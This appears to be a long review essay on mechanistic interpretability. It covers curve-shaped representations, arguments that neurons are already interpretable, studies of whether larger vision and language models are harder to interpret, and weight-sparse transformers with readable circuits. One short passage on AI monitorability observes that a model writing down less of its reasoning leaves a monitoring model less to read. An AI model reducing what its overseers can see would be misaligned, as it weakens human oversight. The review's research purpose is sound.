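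A network can compute by rotating points around a circle. Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* describes networks that represent the seven days of the week as points in a plane. Rotating the plane by a seventh of a turn moves each day to the next, so one operation replaces seven separate facts.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They found that the model represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through a handful of dimensions. A straight line of the same size would put 79 and 80 characters too close together to tell apart, and a separate direction for every count would need far more dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare the count with the line's width.

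Curves also matter when altering a model. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next picture of a car in a valley, and found that the car's position lay along a curve in the activations. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump. This is good evidence that the network uses the curve, though in a much simpler setting than language.

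Some of the apparent disorder in language models comes from the tools used to study them. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder described the same curve with 23 items, whose labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and words related to absorption. It would be hard to guess from the list that the curve was about rhyme. A few items, such as one for boundaries between XML tags, have no obvious connection with rhyme, so either their labels are wrong or the curve doesn't account for everything the items represent.

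Sheppard and colleagues take work of this kind, including papers by Gurnee and colleagues and by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), as a sign that language models have learned good representations of these topics. But researchers knew the shape of weekdays, colours and counts in advance, so even a long list of such successes is weak evidence about how much of a model this kind of work can explain.

### The case that networks are already clean

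Nick Cammarata co-authored *Zoom In*, which helped make polysemantic neurons famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence, and that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable parts. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. If that belief is wrong, they can go back to studying neurons directly.

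Cammarata starts with the original examples. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share. *Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons and recovered later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

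Cammarata's main experiment was on InceptionV1, the image classifier behind those examples. The original team could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on weak tools and design flaws that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added design improvements that other engineers had made to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

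Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

For language models, he treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as two separate poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. He cautions that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret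 only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

Cammarata disagrees with the theory of superposition about which concepts share a neuron. In the toy models, features shared neurons because they were rarely active together, whether or not they had anything in common. Cammarata expects concepts that share a neuron to be related. But the connection may be as subtle as a V shape found in both cats and cars, and an inventive reader can connect almost any two things after the fact. His claim therefore needs tests that don't rely on a reader's ingenuity.

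### Predicting what neurons do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was easy because the alternatives were random passages. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

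In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge a neuron by what it contributes to later computation as well as by the texts that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. They also found that changing a single fact usually takes many neurons, most of them for concepts related to that fact. Researchers can therefore read the parts of a distributed fact, though this takes more work than looking up one neuron.

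Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a reader must follow in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out a group of neurons that is always on. With that group included, the model needs 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together.

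Even a small percentage of a model's neurons can be a large number. For the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai estimates that about 286,000 neurons are needed per token. Even if each had a perfect one-line description, the full explanation of one predicted word would be longer than most books.

The news report quoted blunter critics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a neuron does is a small part of knowing how it works with the others. If Cammarata is right, each neuron now takes much less effort to interpret, but the work of raising coverage has barely begun.

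Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which all the layers share, but not among neurons, because interference at every step would create too much noise. If this is right, sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream were addressing a real problem, which researchers can mostly avoid by studying neurons instead.

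### Does more data make a topic regular?

Sheppard and colleagues give a reason to expect less fracture on topics with a lot of training data. When examples are scarce, many more functions fit them, and many of those functions are likely to be fractured. They cite Power and colleagues, who discovered grokking and found that it takes exponentially more training steps as the training set shrinks. They also cite Morris and colleagues (2026), who argue that a language model memorises its data until there is too much for a model of its size, and only then begins to generalise.

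The simplest form of this explanation does not fit Othello well. Random games are easy to generate, so the model had plenty of examples, yet it still learned local rules. Small sums are also common in text, yet Llama 3 subtracts using rules based on ranges and digits. The argument from Morris and colleagues fits these cases better because it compares the amount of data with the size of the model. A network with 25 million parameters has plenty of room to store rules about Othello, while a smaller one might have had to find something more compact. If so, enlarging a model without adding data would make it more likely to learn local rules, and adding data would make this less likely.

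When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. They led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the right language. Researchers could also replace "opposite" with "synonym" inside the model, using an intervention of about the same strength in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so the larger model was less fragmented in this respect. But these are three of the best-covered languages, and the comparison between models doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

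A sharper test would compare a common and a rare topic with the same structure within one model. The weekdays and the twelve months of the French Republican calendar both form cycles, but far fewer texts mention the Republican months. If the explanation is right, the model should represent the weekdays as a neat loop and the Republican months as a more broken one, and training it on more text about those months should close the loop.

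### Why a good design might use many rules at once

Even with unlimited data, a transformer may have good reasons to use many rules in parallel. The school method for addition goes from right to left, since each column has to wait for a carry from the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and long numbers would need more steps than it has. Engineers who design fast adding circuits have the same problem. Their solution is to work out each carry directly. Say gᵢ is true if the digits in column i add up to ten or more, and pᵢ is true if they add up to exactly nine, so that a carry from the right passes through. With the units as column 0, the carry into the thousands is

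g₂ or (p₂ and g₁) or (p₂ and p₁ and g₀)

For 457 + 546, the units make 13 and the other two columns each make 9, so the last bracket is true and the thousands column gets a 1. A circuit can test all three possibilities at once. Someone inspecting its parts one at a time would find many special cases, although a short formula generates them all.

The formula suggests that we can tell parallel design from spaghetti code by asking whether a short description generates all the rules. For Othello-GPT's legal-move neurons, all 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence in the rulebook, and the model has to check every square separately anyway. A reader who understands one corner of the board can guess what to look for in the others, which makes interpretation much easier.

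The rules for tracking the board do less well. The rule about A4 doesn't follow from the rules of Othello, and other rules have to correct its mistakes. Some guesswork may be unavoidable, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. The model also can't build on the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in the late layers, whose output the early layers can't use at the next move.

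Parallel rules can be efficient to run but inefficient to learn. If a network stores a separate copy of a rule for every square, improving one copy doesn't improve the others. Kumar and colleagues attribute this problem to fracture. The loop of weekdays avoids it because the same rotation works for all seven days.

### Regular structures that nobody can name

A regular structure isn't necessarily one people can interpret. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates the assumption that networks represent things as directions from the assumption that those directions mean something to people. The same distinction applies to curves. A loop of twelve points could represent the months, the hours on a clock or the notes of a musical scale, and researchers recognise the months because they can see which words activate each point.

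Sometimes a shape inside a model helps people find a new concept. Goodfire reports that a clean curve in a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA) revealed a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. The curve put the samples in order, so researchers could compare them along it to find out what was changing. This worked because they already knew a lot about the samples. By contrast, someone who had never learned trigonometry could measure every wave in the modular-addition network exactly without realising that the network was adding.

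## Measurements of whether larger models are harder to interpret (2023–2026)

Othello-GPT, the modular-addition network and Claude 3.5 Haiku differ in size, but also in their tasks and in the methods researchers used on them, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of size. Measuring that effect requires applying the same test to several models. Researchers have done this with both image classifiers and language models, though what they counted as interpretable varies a lot between studies.

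### Guessing which picture activates a neuron

Olah's sketch relied on one expert's impression of how clear the neurons in a few image classifiers were. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used judgments from more than 1,900 online workers to compare how interpretable nine classifiers were, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

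There were good reasons to expect the larger models to be easier to interpret. In a model with more neurons, more features can have their own neuron, and earlier work had found that models trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

Each participant saw nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. They then had to pick which of two new pictures activates the neuron more, so guessing would be right half the time. In most of these networks, the "neuron" was a channel, a set of copies of one neuron that respond to different parts of the picture. The researchers drew 84 neurons at random from each model, tested each one with 30 people, and collected over 130,000 answers.

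With photographs as the examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Pre-training models on 400 million pictures instead of about a million did not clearly improve participants' performance. The models' accuracy on a standard set of photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants did no better on the more accurate models. When the examples were artificial images generated to activate the neuron, participants did worse on the more accurate models. The generation method may partly explain this, because researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each model.

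A score of 80% makes the neurons look clearer than they are, because the two new pictures came from the extremes of each neuron's range. Scores dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme pictures. The test also covers only a small part of interpretation, working out what activates a neuron. Someone could get every answer right without knowing what the neuron contributes to the classifier's decision.

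### A flaw in the picture test

Participants can also pick the right picture without understanding the neuron, by ruling out the other picture if it looks like the examples that don't activate the neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the neuron's range, which contain almost no information about it. Without this strategy, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

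In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from these new baselines, the transformer is ahead by three or four points, so the small differences between models in that study are unreliable. Its main result is more reliable, because a large benefit from scale should still have been visible, but shifting baselines could have hidden a modest one.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced an automatic score that agrees well with people's answers and can therefore cover far more neurons. According to Colin and colleagues, the score showed that models differ mainly in how many very unclear neurons they have, which Zimmermann and colleagues linked to superposition. Averages may therefore hide a difference in how much work two models take to interpret, even if their typical neurons are equally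 clear.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that elimination can't solve. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers and showed people where each feature is active in nine pictures. In one test, people clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The scores for clicking run from 0 to 100, with 50 for chance:

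| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 |

All the models except ViT-S are the same size, so size can't explain why ViT-B did best. The last four are foundation models, trained for general use, and they classify photographs more accurately than ViT-B. But people found their features harder to locate and agreed less when describing them. The two models trained on labelled photographs are the only pair that differs mainly in size, and the larger of the two was easier to interpret.

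Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, because none of the correlations between the two was statistically significant. But with only six models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to reach significance. All six correlations between interpretability and performance at classifying images or dividing them into regions were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. The results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a moderate tendency for more capable vision models to be harder to interpret.

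How compact a feature is within the picture predicted people's scores much better, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages compact features, is among the most capable of the six models and did much better than DINOv2. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions, so a researcher's sense of having understood a model is weak evidence that they have.

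In some comparisons of vision models, the less capable ones are not easier to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced automatic measures of how clear and how polysemantic a model's components are. Among convolutional networks, the smaller and less accurate ones usually scored lower on interpretability. Vision transformers usually scored low too, so a model's design can matter as well as its size. By Cammarata's own assessment, his retrained versions of InceptionV1 stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

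### How many neurons a feature takes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models, measured how widely features are spread across neurons. It used linear probes that could read only a limited number of neurons, k. If a probe with k = 1 detects French text as well as a probe that reads hundreds of neurons, the feature is concentrated in one neuron, and researchers know which neuron to study.

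"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) tested seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on more than 100 features. These included the programming language of a file, the grammatical role of a word, a person's occupation, and compound words such as "social security". On average, features became concentrated in fewer neurons as the models grew. By this measure, larger models are slightly easier to interpret.

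The average combines several patterns. Some features had their own neuron only in the larger models, and others split into finer features. Many didn't change with size, or changed without a consistent trend.

Splitting can make a feature look more scattered than it is. Suppose a small model has one neuron for French, and a larger model has separate neurons for French nouns, French verbs and so on. In a text with 100 French words, 40 of them nouns, the noun neuron is never wrong when it is active, so its precision is 1. But it finds only 40 of the 100 words, so its recall is 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues combined the two into a single score,

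F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 1 for the small model's neuron and 0.57 for the larger model's. The score has dropped sharply, although a reader would find "French noun" just as easy to understand as "French".

In early layers, neurons typically responded to many unrelated phrases, and a compound word was recognisable only from a combination of neurons. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one general property, such as whether the text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they could not prove that a neuron has only one meaning. They also had to choose which features to look for in advance, so they could not find features that exist only in larger models and that nobody had thought of.

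### The same circuit in models of different sizes

A feature is only one part of an explanation. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- choosing the right name, the Mary-and-John task that Chen and colleagues used on GPT-2
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a person's name
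- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing "are" and not "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

For each model and task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it. They measured a circuit's size by counting its attention heads and whole layers of neurons.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both names and verbs, and 0.9 for years. The exact values mean little, because each correlation is based on only a handful of models and circuit sizes fluctuated a lot during training.

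However, models of every size from 160 million parameters up did the name task in much the same way, while the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Some attention heads found and copied the right name. Others lowered the score of a name that appeared twice, and a third group steered the copying heads away from that name. The 160-million-parameter model differed in lacking one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated words.

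Whether a larger model takes more effort to interpret depends on the reader's goal. Listing every part takes longer, but someone who already understands the small model knows what to look for. The circuits in larger models also changed less during training, so an explanation should stay accurate for longer. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head that copied names abruptly stopped doing so partway through training, and other heads took over.

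Tigges and colleagues found circuits with an approximate method that needs the same number of runs whatever the model's size. More accurate methods, which test connections by altering them one at a time, need more runs as the model grows. Even with the approximate method, the team left out the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters because they required too much computation.

### A skill that only the largest model had

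The Chinchilla study that critics of mechanistic interpretability often cite is unusual among these experiments, because Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, deliberately chose a skill that smaller models lack: answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy on a broad exam with four options per question, scored by the letter the model chose or by the answer text it found most likely:

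| Parameters | By letter | By answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model encoded some of the correct answers but couldn't connect them to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues tried to explain how the largest model makes this connection, but not how it determines the correct answer.

Methods from much smaller models worked for finding the relevant parts of this model, which has 70 billion parameters. Just 32 of its 5,120 attention heads, together with 13 layers of neurons, accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

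Working out what the parts represent was harder. The most interesting attention heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the signals these heads use to find the letter to three numbers without harming performance. They guessed that the numbers encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the same three numbers should work for any labels. When random letters replaced A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla itself also did badly on those questions. The numbers apparently combine general information about list position with something specific to the letters A to D.

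This is evidence that a real skill in a large model can be messy, but not that the model's size made it messy. No small Chinchilla model can do the task, so there is no simpler version of the skill for comparison. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because it is especially hard to learn. If they are right, a small model trained on many more of these questions could provide the missing comparison.

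### Grouped-query attention

All the Pythia models use the original form of attention, but many newer models use a variant that may affect how easy their circuits are to find. An attention head works with three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and a function called softmax turns the results into proportions that add up to 1. The head then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. For head i,

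output = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query.

In the original form, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group g keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values:

output = softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g

Engineers made query heads share keys and values to save memory, because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set and the model stores a seventh as much as it would if every head had its own.

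Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention a model uses matters more for interpretability than its number of parameters. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Each attention head was scored by how much damage its removal caused on two of the three tasks, and by how much attention it paid to the place where the pattern first appeared on the third, induction. Venkatesh then removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. A low number of removed heads means that the task depends on few heads.

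Induction means continuing a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, the model should predict "B" after the next "A". The other tasks were recalling facts, such as the capital of France, and choosing between the names Mary and John. "Shared facts" are those that every model in a family could recall.

| Model | Induction | Shared facts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | more than 20 | 135 | 5 |
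| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 50 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 93 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model can't do the induction task, so its first figure means little.)

Size has no consistent effect in this table. In the Pythia family, the count for facts falls and then rises as the models get larger, and in the Qwen family it doesn't change. The difference between the families is much bigger. If grouped-query attention is the cause, that would be good news, because most leading models in use have it or something similar.

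But the families also differ in their training data, how they split text into tokens, and how their developers trained them. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that a proper test would need matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The Pythia models were also tested on 84 shared facts using sentences to complete, while the Qwen models were tested on 230 using questions to answer.

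The counts also use different units. Removing one shared set of keys and values disables all six or seven heads that depend on it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 such sets, whereas Pythia-1.4B has 384 independent heads. If each of the six removals in the induction test took out a different set, Qwen lost 11% of its sets, while Pythia lost 6% of its heads. By this measure, Qwen's induction circuit is less concentrated than Pythia's. For facts, Qwen is still the more concentrated model, at 2% compared with 13% for Pythia.

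Venkatesh writes that breaking the smallest Qwen model's recall of facts takes eight removals, but the paper's table gives one. The paper also describes an abrupt change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which a single removal is enough. If the table is right, the number of removals needed doesn't change. Another measurement supports some kind of change. Removing every attention head in the first layer reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones.

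That measurement also casts doubt on what the low counts mean. Every later layer builds on the output of the first, so damage there may garble whatever the model reads. When Venkatesh removed heads from other layers as a check, it did no harm. These results show that the first layer is important, but not that it contains a mechanism for recalling facts.

The details look more like general damage to the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same first-layer head ranked first for both facts and names. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for the two tasks share a set of keys and values. A simple test would be to remove the head and check whether the model can still continue ordinary text. If it can't, removing that head reveals little about where the model stores its facts.

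Venkatesh also considers Qwen's circuits more stable. When each model was tested on all the facts it knew, not just the shared ones, the count for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to 4, while the Qwen counts stayed at 1. General damage to the model would also keep the counts stable, because a model that can't process the question will fail on any set of facts. Pythia-6.9B's drop is also larger than most of the differences between model sizes.

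Even if a count of one did identify a real circuit, it would only give the location, and researchers would still have to work out what the head does. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, rates grouped-query attention 6 out of 10 for interpretability, the same as the original form of attention. These ratings are one person's judgement and mainly reflect which tools and theories exist for each design.

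### Is there a best range of capability?

Some interpretability researchers expect their methods to work best on models of middling capability. On this view, models weaker than GPT-2 are too primitive to use human-like concepts, so intuitions about how they work are unreliable, and findings about them may not apply to larger models. Very capable models are difficult to study because experiments take more time and computing power and sparse autoencoders need bigger dictionaries. These models' features may also be finer and more complex. The expected pattern resembles Olah's curve without its first peak.

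The lower limit is partly about how useful an explanation is, not how much effort it takes. The clocks explain the modular-addition network very completely, even if we learn little about a chatbot from them. At the upper end, Adler and Shavit's limit on how many features a network can compute makes it less worrying that, as people sometimes add, wider networks have exponentially more room for features. Interpreting large networks is expensive in practice, but cheaper computing and automatic tools could raise the upper limit.

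The existing measurements aren't enough to locate either limit. The Pythia comparisons start below GPT-2 but end at 6.9 billion parameters, and Chinchilla is a single model from 2022. A proper test would apply the same measure to a series of models from GPT-2 to the strongest ones available.

### Larger models do more, but the tests stay the same

Researchers can compare circuits in a small and a large model only on tasks that both can do, which excludes abilities unique to the large model. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, every model except the smallest ended up about equally good at the four tasks, even though the larger models were more capable in general. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may well show different trends.

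This problem affects the whole field. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that most circuit studies use small models. It also repeats the term "streetlight interpretability", which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses for the preference for simple tasks. The term refers to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

These experiments therefore measure the effort needed to explain a particular behaviour. If explaining how a model chooses between Mary and John takes about as long in a large model as in a small one, that counts against the idea that every part of a network gets more tangled as the network grows. The share of a model's behaviours that researchers can explain could still fall a long way, because a model that can also write working software has many more behaviours to explain.

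The vision studies partly avoid this problem because they take neurons or features from each model instead of looking for the same ones in all of them. If larger models had learned mostly strange new features, participants should have found their features harder to interpret. But the studies tested only whether people could tell what activates a feature, and they used the same kind of photographs throughout. They estimate how clear a typical feature is, not how many features a model has or how much of its behaviour those features explain.

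The study of Chinchilla's multiple-choice skill is the clearest attempt to explain a skill that is new in a larger model, and its explanation was incomplete. It also shows why it is hard to get evidence on whether larger models are harder to interpret. Researchers can't compare a new skill across model sizes because smaller models lack it, and a skill that several models share isn't what makes the largest one more powerful.

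Researchers could get around this by testing each model on a task that it can do and the next smaller model can't. They could then record how long each explanation takes and how well it predicts the effects of interventions. If each model's newest skill kept getting harder to explain, that would be evidence that capability makes interpretation harder, even if old skills stayed easy to explain. To estimate coverage, they could pick passages at random from each model's output, spend a fixed time on each, and count how many they can explain.

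Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", their term for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models scale. It is plausible that people can explain a shrinking share of what models do, because capabilities have grown quickly while most circuit studies have kept to simple tasks, but none of the experiments above measures that share.

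### Watching what a model does

Some warnings that AI is becoming more opaque rest on a different kind of evidence, about how easily AI systems can be monitored. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests of new models indicate that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

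AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Monitoring in this sense rarely involves weights. Typically, a second AI model reads the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting. This can become harder without the network becoming more tangled. For example, telling a model to write down less of its reasoning gives the monitor less to read but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

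## Training or taking apart networks so that they are less tangled (2025–2026)

Researchers can also try to make networks less tangled instead of interpreting them as they are. For example, Sheppard and colleagues reward activations that compress well. Other teams force most of a network's weights to zero, split the weights of a finished network into simpler pieces, or add a layer of concepts with human labels.

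### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one position in the list of numbers that makes up the stream). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers whose neurons have only a few such connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. Such a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, because every extra neuron uses up connections.

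The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave every node an on/off switch. (A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.) Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training text. An optimiser then adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to minimise

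task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ sets how much a small circuit matters. They usually accepted a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Pruning in this way finds circuits that are sufficient for a task. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, and performance dropped severely. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text.

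### A circuit that matches quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), one sparse model picks the matching closing mark using five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel.

The model first encodes single marks in one residual channel and double marks in another. Two neurons in the first layer combine them. One is a detector, positive for either kind of mark, and the other is a classifier, positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the head always attends wherever the detector is high.

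Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the string so far consists of an opening mark and ten other tokens, the query is 1, and the detector is 5 at the mark and 0 elsewhere. The proportion of attention that goes to the mark is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) = 0.94

If the classifier is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. The sign determines which mark the last part of the model writes.

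The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. But its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and some nodes have other meanings elsewhere in the training text. We can therefore understand how the circuit works without understanding everything its parts do.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore fail to close long nested lists properly, and tests confirm that it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. This is a small example of interpretability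 predicting a strange failure before anyone had observed it, as Soares wanted.

The account of this circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand, leaving out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 connections between them. They spent only about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple. OpenAI says that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

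### Capability, circuit size and computing cost

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. This result is favourable for larger models, but the circuits were all for the same 20 simple tasks.

Comparing models by their number of nonzero weights also understates the complexity of the larger one. When the numbers are equal, each neuron in the larger model has fewer connections to follow, but specifying which weights are nonzero takes more information. Choosing 1 million weights out of 10 million takes about 4.7 million bits, while choosing them out of 100 million takes about 8.1 million.

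Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The widely used H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this extra computing "a terrible cost" of a method that guarantees clean circuits.

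Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a large language model has. They don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. Instead, they hope to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in stronger models.

They also tried to interpret an ordinary model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. These experiments show that some concepts carry over between the models, but not that the two models use the same circuits.

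### Can a small circuit be an artefact?

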